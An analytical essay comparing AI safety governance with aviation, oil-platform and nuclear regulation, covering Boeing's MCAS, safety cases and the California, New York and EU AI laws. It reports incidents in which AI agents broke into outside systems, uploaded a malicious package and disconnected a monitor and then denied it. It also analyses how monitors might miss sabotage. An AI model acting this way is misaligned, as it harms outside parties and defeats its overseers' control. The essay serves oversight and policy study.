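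In 2016 Boeing let MCAS, an automatic flight-control function on the 737 MAX, move the tail about four times as far as before. Some FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers did not. Boeing also persuaded the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans to Boeing.

On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia made MCAS repeatedly push the nose down until the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing 189 people. In December, the FAA estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the problem. The agency had told pilots how to respond and let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in a similar way and killed 157 people, bringing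 the total to 346.

China grounded the MAX the next day, and most other countries quickly followed. The FAA waited until March 13, then kept the aircraft grounded for 20 months, until Boeing had changed MCAS so that it compared both sensors and no longer activated repeatedly.

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each company employee who acts on its behalf, and companies may not interfere with those employees' work. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS. Before the FAA delegates approval of a new safety-critical feature, it must check the assumptions about how pilots will react.

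Boeing still had safety problems after the reform. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because workers had not put back four bolts. Nobody died. Federal investigators blamed both Boeing and the FAA's weak oversight.

### Self-assessment with nobody delegating

The Boeing employees who did delegated checks acted for the FAA, which could question them or take over the checks itself. In 2019 the FAA took over final approval of each new MAX, and it returned part of that job to Boeing only in September 2025. The staff who assess models at OpenAI or Anthropic act for their employer, and no public agency can withdraw their authority because none granted it.

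Regulators can still add value, even though the FAA failed to stop the MAX before the crashes. An AI company could make the same mistakes as Boeing with even less chance that an outsider would notice. A developer might test a model and then train it further, so that its assessment describes a weaker system than the final one, as Boeing's did. It might also assume that a human reviewer will catch an agent's harmful actions, without measuring how often reviewers do so under pressure.

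Commercial pressure is harder to test for. Boeing employees who acted for the FAA had a duty to the agency as well as to the company. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39 percent of those who responded reported perceiving potential undue pressure.

The MAX is also a warning about Amodei's proposal, because a government that authorized private evaluators would also be delegating checks. Evaluators who did not work for the developer would avoid Boeing's most obvious conflict of interest, but they would still have some conflict if the developer chose and paid them.

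### Accident investigators and near misses

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates civil aviation accidents in the United States. Congress made it fully independent of the Department of Transportation in 1975, partly because investigators may have to criticize the FAA, which is part of that department. The president appoints its five members with the Senate's consent, and no more than three may come from the same party.

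An airline must notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) immediately after an accident. The board takes control of the wreckage and the flight recorders, and usually publishes a preliminary report within about a month. It invites the manufacturer, the airline and the unions to lend technical experts, because they know the aircraft best. These experts may not release findings on their own, and the board writes the conclusions. The board cannot fine anyone or ground an aircraft, but it makes recommendations, and the FAA must respond to them within 90 days. Lawyers cannot use the board's report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, which makes it easier for investigators to concentrate on causes.

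In September 2019 the board criticized Boeing's assumption about how pilots would react to MCAS. Boeing had simulated an unwanted activation without the other alarms a failed sensor would set off, so its test pilots had an easier task than the crews who died.

Waiting for accidents to reveal hazards can get people killed. On December 1, 1974, a TWA jet approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same procedure and narrowly avoided a crash. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

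The FAA started a reporting program in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licenses. NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over the reports in 1976. It removes identifying details before sharing the findings. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the FAA will normally not impose a fine or suspension. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes. Because reporting is voluntary, the reports do not show how common a problem is, but a few similar ones can reveal a hazard that each crew had mistaken for its own error.

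Nobody appears to run an equivalent system for frontier AI developers, with a neutral body to collect the reports and protection for the people who send them.

### Who disclosed the incidents of 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had reached or attacked other people's systems, though the public sometimes heard about it first from other sources.

| Incident | When it happened | When the company knew | Who told the public |
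|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | July | OpenAI made the connection on July 20 | Hugging Face on July 16, then OpenAI on July 21 |
| OpenAI agents take over a German wiki | From mid-May | Weeks before the news reports | Outside researchers and Reuters, in early September |
| OpenAI agent breaches the Medicare portal | June 19 | By August 12 | The Australian government, in September |
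| Anthropic models attack real systems during tests | During testing before release | After a review of more than 141,000 test runs | Anthropic, on July 30 |

OpenAI had an early warning of the Hugging Face break-in. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in late May one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not know about the message board or understand how much the agents were communicating. They had the damaged system rebuilt and restarted the tests, and within days the agents had broken into Hugging Face. As with United's warning in 1974, the information did not reach the people who needed it, although this time they worked for the same company as the people who had it.

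OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public what had happened within about a day of understanding it. It published a technical report five weeks later, alongside a separate one from METR and Redwood Research. For the most severe alerts, it now requires staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

OpenAI did not initially disclose that its agents had made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German-language coding forum. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes the company's explanation that the case was "similar to the ones we'd shared". In aviation, a second similar incident is a good reason to report, because it suggests that the first was not a fluke. The European Union's code of practice did not clearly require disclosure, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure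 framework within weeks*.

On September 16, OpenAI published a voluntary framework for reporting its models' misbehavior, along with six more cases. According to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), any employee can flag a case, and the company's safety and alignment teams review it. OpenAI plans to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, which generally involve other organizations, take longer. An employee who disagrees with a decision not to publish can appeal to senior leadership.

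This improves on deciding each case without a rule. But OpenAI's own staff still judge what is worth reporting, and the cases that affect outsiders most have the loosest deadline. Some delay in announcing a case publicly is reasonable, because attackers could learn about a security hole before the victim has closed it, but warning the victim privately doesn't carry that risk.

The Medicare breach shows why private warnings matter. An internal OpenAI agent, running without the usual safeguards, was assigned to research medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, then broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by another, Services Australia. According to Information Age, OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12. OpenAI did not write to Services Australia until September 10, four weeks later and 83 days after the breach.

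OpenAI sent the warning to an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff found it during a daily check about a day and a half later and confirmed the security hole on September 15. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator did not hear of it until nine days after the email, so the Australian government was also responsible for some of the delay. OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information.

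*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported on September 24 that the government had disclosed the breach and that the prime minister had criticized OpenAI's response. Most of the detailed timeline comes from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released in November at a senator's request. They show that government staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready.

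OpenAI disclosed four more incidents on October 16, involving financial, medical and government data. It rated two of them "critical", but Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, noted that it had taken months to discover or disclose them. Four days later, OpenAI disclosed the cases in which agents had weakened its monitoring, this time within weeks.

Anthropic announced its own incidents nine days after OpenAI admitted its role at Hugging Face. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left a test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic later extended its search to 481 million transcripts and found four models that had reached the open internet. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Claude Mythos 5 had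 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and that Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company's website in four runs. Anthropic said it had notified everyone affected.

The test instructions said Claude was in a simulation, so its behavior could look like an honest mistake. But when Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that this was not a simulation, Mythos 5 still attacked, and acknowledged that real harm had become more likely. Anthropic published the transcript so that others could build on its analysis. It also judged that such behavior was unlikely in ordinary use, and noted that Claude had never tried to hide evidence or work with other agents. Outside investigators might well agree, but Anthropic had an obvious interest in finding the risk low.

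### What airlines learned about advertising safety

Amodei's habit of talking about AI's dangers has also drawn a comparison with airlines. Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson*, argues that promoting Anthropic as the safe company implies that the rest of the industry is unsafe. Airlines learned long ago to keep the word "safety" out of their advertisements because it makes people think of crashes.

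Gioino draws on research by the historian Richard Popp, who found that by the 1930s airlines already had unwritten rules against raising safety concerns in advertisements, which did not show mountains, night flights, large bodies of water or maintenance work. Pan Am broke with this custom in the 1980s, when it promoted its security during a wave of hijackings and bomb threats. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. Linshi (2015), in *Why Airlines Don't Talk About Safety In Their Ads*, similarly says that airlines avoid the subject because passengers do not want to be reminded of the risk.

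Gioino cites a Quinnipiac poll in which more than three-quarters of Americans trusted AI only rarely or sometimes, but the poll does not show that Amodei's warnings caused this distrust. Amodei blames the industry's failure to deliver the benefits it promised, and the incidents of 2026 probably added to the distrust.

Gioino's argument may be good marketing advice, but it has little to do with making a product safe. Airlines avoided the subject of safety even in the 1930s, when flying was far more dangerous than it is now. Today the public can learn about accidents even if airlines leave safety out of their advertisements, because the NTSB publishes its accident reports even if the airline objects. By contrast, much of what the public knows about dangerous behavior by AI models comes from the companies that built them.

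## Safety cases: written arguments that a system is safe enough

An aircraft manufacturer has to show the FAA that its design meets rules the agency has already written. A British company that runs a nuclear plant or an oil platform must instead write its own argument, backed by evidence, that the facility is safe enough, and a regulator decides whether to accept it. Engineers call such an argument a safety case. Google DeepMind and Anthropic now write arguments of this kind about their AI models, and OpenAI wants to, but the companies' own leaders decide whether an argument is good enough.

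### The parts of a safety case

Suppose a teacher wants to walk a class across a frozen lake. The claim is that the ice will carry them. The argument is that clear ice 10 centimeters thick can hold people walking in a spread-out line, and that the ice on this route is at least that thick. The evidence is a published table of safe thicknesses, plus measurements from holes drilled every 50 meters that morning. The thinnest ice measured was 15 centimeters. The scope of the case is limited to crossing this route on foot today, while the air stays below freezing.

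A colleague can now look for the weak point. If a stream enters the lake near the far shore, moving water may have thinned the ice between two of the holes. The table and the measurements are correct, but they don't prove that the whole route is thick enough. If the teacher had only said "I checked the ice", the colleague would have had much less to question.

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, proposed that AI developers use safety cases. They list the same four parts, though they call the claim an objective. The author of a safety case has to assume that the system is unsafe until the argument shows otherwise, and the argument has to be about outcomes. A developer therefore has to explain why following its safety framework keeps the risk acceptable, as well as show that it followed the framework, just as the teacher would have to explain why 50 meters between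 holes is close enough.

### Piper Alpha and the power to refuse

On July 6, 1988, workers on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, restarted a pump. The day shift had taken off its safety valve for maintenance and covered the opening with a metal plate that was not tight. A permit recorded the valve's removal, but the night shift did not know about it. Gas escaped and exploded, and the fire burst the large gas pipelines that linked Piper Alpha to other platforms. The disaster killed 167 people.

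Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, found that government inspections of the platform had been too superficial to test its safety. An inspector had visited the month before. In 1990 Cullen recommended that every operator submit a safety case for each platform. He also wanted a different regulator, because the Department of Energy was responsible for both offshore safety and oil production. Responsibility for offshore safety went to the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace-safety regulator.

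Under regulations from 1992, an operator had to identify the hazards that could cause a major accident and show that it had reduced the risks as far as reasonably practicable. From November 1995, nobody could legally run a platform in British waters without a safety case that the Executive had accepted. The operator was also legally required to follow the procedures in its own safety case.

British nuclear inspectors had worked in a similar way for longer. Parliament introduced licenses for commercial reactors in 1959, two years after a fire at the Windscale reactor spread radioactive material across northern England. Today the Office for Nuclear Regulation attaches 36 standard conditions to each site license. They require the operator to produce safety cases and keep the plant within the limits set in those cases. The regulator can withhold permission for the next stage of a project if the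 safety case is too weak.

Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence that safety cases work, partly because disasters are too rare to provide much data. Most practitioners still consider safety cases effective.

### From oil platforms to AI models

Buhl and colleagues sketched a safety case for a model that anyone with a free account could use. The objective is to keep the annual chance of the model causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths below 1 in 10 million. The argument is that the model could not cause such harm even if it tried, because its capabilities stay below a series of limits. The evidence comes from tests, consultations with experts and outside red-teaming. The case expires once the model has improved by more than a stated margin, such as a year of expected gains from better prompting and tools.

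The researchers offered this only as an illustration and did not vouch for the result. As with flight software, no feasible amount of testing could confirm a number this low. The case therefore depends on whether the capability limits are set at the right level, which is the same problem developers already have with their thresholds.

An argument that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability also fails once the model gains that ability. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) examines what a developer could argue about scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals and hides its abilities. The developer could argue that the model cannot scheme, that it could not do serious harm by scheming, or that the controls around it would stop the harm. Evidence that the model is not inclined to scheme could support any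 of these arguments.

Google DeepMind's framework calls for a safety case review before the company releases a model that has reached a relevant Critical Capability Level. In September 2025 the company extended these reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research. Its own governance bodies judge whether each safety case is adequate.

Anthropic moved in the same direction in February 2026, when it replaced fixed lists of controls for future models with a request for "a strong argument". For models with wide access inside an organization, it recommends that developers argue that the models will not carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic admits that this flexibility has a drawback, because developers may have very different ideas of what counts as a good argument.

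### Anthropic's argument about sabotage

Anthropic practiced writing a safety case before its policy required one. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published a trial report on the company's summer 2025 models and found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that misaligned actions by the models would contribute substantially to a catastrophe. The misalignment chapter of the August 2026 Risk Report contains a longer argument, mainly about Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2.

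Anthropic calls a model's internal computation misaligned if it could influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to Claude's constitution, which describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave. Honest mistakes do not count. The chapter covers eight ways a misaligned model could do lasting damage, such as deliberately doing poor safety research, planting hidden flaws in code to help later models, or copying its own weights to outside computers.

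Some misalignment is already known. Unknown misalignment could be pervasive, which means that it affects the model's behavior in many situations and should appear in tests, or context-dependent, which means that it appears only in conditions that the tests might miss. For each kind, Anthropic breaks the risk down in the same way:

risk = chance that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

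Anthropic then makes eight main claims.

| | Claim | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Models do badly in tests of hiding their reasoning and actions |
| 2 | Expected harm from known misalignment is low | The misbehavior seen so far was not catastrophic and mostly served the assigned task |
| 3 | Unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Earlier models, deliberately misaligned test models, the training process and alignment tests |
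| 4 | Expected harm from unknown, severe, context-dependent misalignment is low | Similar evidence, with less confidence |
| 5 | Safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | Sabotage would take several attempts, and monitoring should catch at least one |
| 6 | Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment | Mostly the difficulty of acting without detection |
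| 7 | The analysis of threats is sufficient | Anthropic looked for other routes to catastrophe and found none that it considered serious enough to add |
| 8 | The risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | Few people would want to do it, and evading the monitoring would be hard |

Because Anthropic is only modestly confident in its safeguards against pervasive misalignment (Claim 6), it needs to be right that such misalignment is very unlikely (Claim 3). Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of pervasive misalignment is 1 in 1,000 and that safeguards would fail to prevent 40 percent of the harm. Under the formula, the expected loss is 0.001 × 0.4, or 0.04 percent of the full catastrophe. If the chance is instead 1 in 20, the expected loss is 2 percent, 50 times as much.

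### The evidence that models cannot hide

Claim 1 supports most of the others. A model has covert capabilities if it can intentionally get around the methods Anthropic uses to monitor it. thezvi describes evidence that Anthropic's models are poor at four abilities a secret saboteur would need: reasoning without a visible trace, leaving things out of its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers), disguising its actions, and choosing carefully when to act.

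Most of this evidence comes from tests, and a model good at hiding might hide its ability in them too. Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false, because those claims rely on the absence of observed sabotage as evidence that none occurred. thezvi thinks Claim 1 is probably true for now but will become less true as models improve.

Anthropic lists this problem first among four limitations of the chapter. Models might also change suddenly as they get larger, making experience with earlier ones a poor guide. They might recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes and behave better during them. Some context-dependent misalignment might also be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects.

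The argument that monitoring would catch a saboteur (Claim 5) is also weaker if the chances of catching each attempt are not independent. If sabotage takes 20 attempts and a monitor has an independent 10 percent chance of catching each one, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. But if the monitor has a blind spot for that kind of behavior, it may miss all 20, just as several AI filters can miss the same attack.

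thezvi doubted that Anthropic would notice, because the company had found three of its models' attacks on real systems only when it looked back through old test records. The record of detection then got worse. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, that search had missed a set of transcripts with a fourth attack, from January. Staff found the missing transcripts in August while gathering files for METR. A much wider search found nothing else as serious. These were cybersecurity tests, so they say little about how well Anthropic monitors ordinary work inside the company, but an attack on a real system went unnoticed for about seven months.

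Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic thought its claims, taken at face value, supported "very low" for the eight pathways, but it sensibly chose the higher rating because it had become less certain. thezvi noticed that Claim 8 puts the risk from engineered misalignment at "low", so the total could not have been "very low" anyway. Readers could spot this only because Anthropic had listed its claims separately.

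thezvi's broader objection is to Claim 7. If a company lists eight dangers and explains how it has dealt with each, this is weak evidence that it could deal with a ninth. At OpenAI, much of the damage before the Hugging Face break-in was incidental, including some to the training process itself. Anthropic's chapter focuses on intentional harm and would largely leave such damage out.

### Who accepts the argument

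Under Anthropic's policy, the company's own experts draft each Risk Report and colleagues look for weaknesses, usually with some comments from trusted outsiders. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the report after this decision.

Only reports that rely heavily on comparisons with competitors need approval from the board and the trust. If Anthropic also judges that industry-wide risk is high, the report must describe competitors' models and safeguards, the benefits of continuing, and what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. These requirements are useful, but they apply only when Anthropic admits that it is relying on such comparisons.

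The timing also differs. An offshore operator needs an accepted safety case before running a platform, whereas Anthropic publishes Risk Reports on a regular schedule, not before each release. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of concluding that an internal model poses significantly more misalignment or research risk than earlier ones, and the model may already be in use by then. Anthropic reviews models before using them internally, but outsiders see the full argument later.

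The policy does give critics inside the company material to examine, because at least 200 employees receive the unredacted report. Outside reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. When the policy requires their review, they assess both the reasoning and the redactions, and Anthropic may restrict only their disclosure of its confidential information.

The outside review of the August misalignment chapter was more limited. Jurkovic and colleagues called their review "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on the internal version of the report, so they could examine Anthropic's reasoning much better than they could check the accuracy of the underlying evidence.

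Anthropic thinks outside bodies should probably decide which developers have to make these arguments and which arguments are adequate. The Health and Safety Executive has done roughly this for oil platforms since the 1990s. Anthropic's policy cannot create such a regulator. The company could agree in advance not to release a model if an outside reviewer rejected its argument, but the policy does not commit it to this.

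### What the public version left out

The August report's chapter on AI research had a closer outside check. From August 12 to October 29, METR studied internal measurements and interviewed Anthropic researchers (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR did not ask for or receive access to try the unreleased models itself.

The public report described AI as significantly speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. Given its own figure of 1.97, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The difference matters because Anthropic's threshold is a doubling.

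METR accepted Anthropic's low risk rating but disagreed with how the company presented the evidence on the threshold. People who read only the public version could not have known how close the estimate was to the threshold.

In METR's own estimate for October, most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. A score combining many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, but the same analysis gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times under different assumptions about how hard the tasks were. METR attributed about 80 percent of the increase to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. These measurements are too imprecise to give much support to a safety argument that depends on the speedup being below two.

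Outsiders cannot properly check METR's work either. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together. According to Brinsa, METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and conceded that the redactions made its work harder to check. He defended the redactions on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

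METR published its review on November 5. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic had told investors that week that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted parts, thought from the public evidence that Anthropic had already crossed it. Anthropic announced on November 10 that it had.

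The next safety argument will be harder to make. Anthropic recommends "very high evidentiary standards" for models beyond this threshold, because AI systems may by then do much of the research behind the risk assessment and could manipulate it. The August report already included Claude's review of its misalignment chapter. Claude raised a reasonable concern that Anthropic's training could have made its alignment tests less informative. But a developer worried about hidden sabotage can't give much weight to a favorable review from the model it is assessing.

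### Safety cases as paperwork

On September 2, 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after midair refueling. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a hot pipe, a danger that had been part of the design for decades. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had finished a safety case for the aircraft the year before.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that a careful safety case would have found the danger and prevented the Nimrod crash. BAE had left about 40 percent of the hazards open and another 30 percent unclassified, but gave its customer the impression that the work was complete. The people involved assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for some 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. QinetiQ, which was supposed to give independent advice, did not challenge BAE's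 work properly, and the Ministry of Defence accepted that work.

The ministry could have rejected the argument, and its failure to do so shows that the power to reject is not enough if the people who hold it expect to approve. Anthropic's reliance on experience with earlier models, one of its four lines of support for Claim 3, somewhat resembles the belief that the Nimrod must be safe because it had flown for so long. Anthropic does list sudden changes between models as a limitation.

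Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, thinks the problem is partly in the method itself. In a 2011 paper on safety cases in certification, she argued that people who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. More detailed paperwork does not correct this confirmation bias. Leveson would rather have engineers look for ways the system could cause harm, starting early enough to change the design. thezvi's reading of the August report gives some support to this worry. In thezvi's view, Anthropic concedes an objection at several points and then keeps its conclusion unchanged.

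Buhl and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that safety cases can give false assurance. They reply that an explicit argument is easier to test, because the author has to state assumptions that would otherwise stay hidden and a reviewer can challenge them one by one. Haddon-Cave also wanted to keep the method, but he proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases", making them short and easy to understand, and having them written mainly by people who know the aircraft. A 186-page Risk Report is too long by that standard, although it covers three kinds of catastrophe.

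Leveson's objection and this reply are compatible if different people write the safety case and challenge it. A developer will probably always write a somewhat one-sided case for its own model, so someone else needs the time, the evidence and a reason to attack it. METR (2026) showed that this can work when it published two reviews in May of the chapter on AI research in Anthropic's February Risk Report. One reviewed the existing text, and the other took into account changes METR expected Anthropic to make.

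Even with those changes, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) did not find that the report adequately supported its conclusion. METR pointed out that people tend to give poorly calibrated answers to surveys like the one Anthropic used. It also thought the argument missed the important possibility that AI could speed up research substantially, and dangerously, well before fully automating it. Anthropic's August report included an estimate of that speed-up. But the February report and METR's reviews covered only Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, and by May Anthropic had a stronger one, Mythos Preview.

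## Enforcement in these industries and in AI law, compared

The five enforcement questions have very different answers for American laboratories, nuclear plants, aircraft manufacturers and AI developers. The last column describes AI frameworks as developers first adopted them, before any law applied.

| | Laboratories | Nuclear plants | Aircraft | AI safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rule? | CDC and NIH, mostly as advice; binding rules for listed agents | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | The developer |
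| Who checks compliance? | The institution; federal inspectors for listed agents | NRC inspectors at the plant, and the industry's own institute | The FAA, partly through the manufacturer's employees | The developer, and evaluators it invites |
| Who can refuse permission? | A federal program, for listed agents only | The NRC | The FAA | The developer |
| What does a breach cost? | Registration, funding or fines; often nothing outside those rules | Fines, a shutdown or the license | Fines, grounding or prosecution | Reputation |
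| Who investigates failures? | The institution; federal inspectors for listed agents | The NRC | The National Transportation Safety Board, which is separate from the FAA | The developer, and evaluators it invites |

In each of the older industries, a public agency can stop at least some of the work, which can cost a company more than a fine would. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay about $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had deceived the FAA about the 737 MAX. Roughly 70 percent of that compensated airlines whose aircraft had been grounded.

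The agencies also leave much of the checking to the organizations they regulate. AI developers likewise test their own products, but unlike in these industries, no agency can reject the results.

The older systems differ most in how much they cover. Every commercial power reactor needs a license and every airliner design needs a certificate, but a laboratory needs federal registration only for organisms on a list. Laboratory rules are therefore the weakest of the three, and Anthropic took its best-known term, "AI Safety Level", from them. Even so, a laboratory that finds BSL-3 too expensive cannot redefine it, because two federal agencies wrote the definition.

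### California's SB 53

California was the first American state to pass a law specifically about frontier AI safety. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts SB 53* (2025). It applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but its main duties fall only on large developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

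California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The text of the law, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists ten subjects the framework must address, including capability thresholds, outside assessments, protection of model weights and the risks of using a model inside the company. But the developer chooses its own thresholds and decides how strongly to protect its model weights.

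The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition excludes risks from information that people can already get from a source other than an AI model. A leak from another company's model therefore does not by itself excuse a developer. Critics of Anthropic's first framework had feared that such a leak might excuse one.

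When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. Materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk are illegal, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time.

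SB 53 created no inspectors, so the state depends partly on employees for information. Developers may not punish staff who work on safety risks if they report a serious danger or a violation to the attorney general. Large developers must also set up an anonymous channel for internal reports and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if people are in imminent danger. The term is narrowly defined and covers theft or loss of control of a model that results in death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

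Most of the incidents of 2026 probably fall outside this definition. Nobody was reported hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face or the Australian Medicare portal. The closest match may be the October case, in which an agent disconnected a program from OpenAI's monitor and then denied doing so, but OpenAI could argue that this did not materially raise the risk of a catastrophe. Reports under California's law also go to the state, so they would not have helped the Australian agency that waited four weeks for a warning.

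The public cannot obtain the incident reports under the state's public-records law. From January 2027, the emergency office will publish an anonymized summary every year. The National Transportation Safety Board, by contrast, publishes its reports on individual accidents.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York came close to adopting a standard that developers did not write. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, prohibited large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

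Hochul had already agreed on changes with the legislature. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The objection was fair, because nobody had defined an unreasonable risk for a frontier model. But New York could have told an agency to write a definition. Instead, the amendment Hochul signed on March 27, 2026 removed the prohibition and adopted most of California's approach.

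The final law takes effect on January 1, 2027. It covers the same developers as California's but is stricter in some ways. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

New York is also setting up a permanent office in its Department of Financial Services, which the large developers will pay for. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, notes that this office can write rules. The bill's text, published by the New York State Senate as *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), would let the office require developers to send it their frameworks or publish more about an incident.

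In New York, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement every two years. The statement only has to give the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, whereas a nuclear operator has to convince the NRC that its plant is safe. A developer that fails to file owes $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year, plus any unpaid fees.

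### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act is the only one of the three laws that requires developers to reduce the risk itself. It covers any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes a model has if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of these models must test them, assess and mitigate the systemic risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents without undue delay.

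Developers can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by following a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses must still obey the Act and show that it does so by other adequate means. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, while Meta refused.

A developer that signs the Code must write a safety framework, give the Commission's AI Office access to it, and set criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. If a risk is unacceptable, the developer may not simply go ahead. It proposes the criteria itself, so the standard is still partly its own, but the AI Office can question whether they are good enough. The Code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms.

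These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and restrict or withdraw the model from the European market. Developers of models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission appears to have issued no fines in the first four months, which is too short a time to judge how strict it will be.

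| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which developers? | Above 10²⁶ operations; main duties above $500 million in revenue | The same | Those with general-purpose models on the EU market; strictest duties usually above 10²⁵ operations |
| Must they follow their own framework? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if they signed the Code |
| Must they meet another standard of safety? | No | No | Yes, they must assess and mitigate systemic risk |
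| How soon must they report incidents? | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code |
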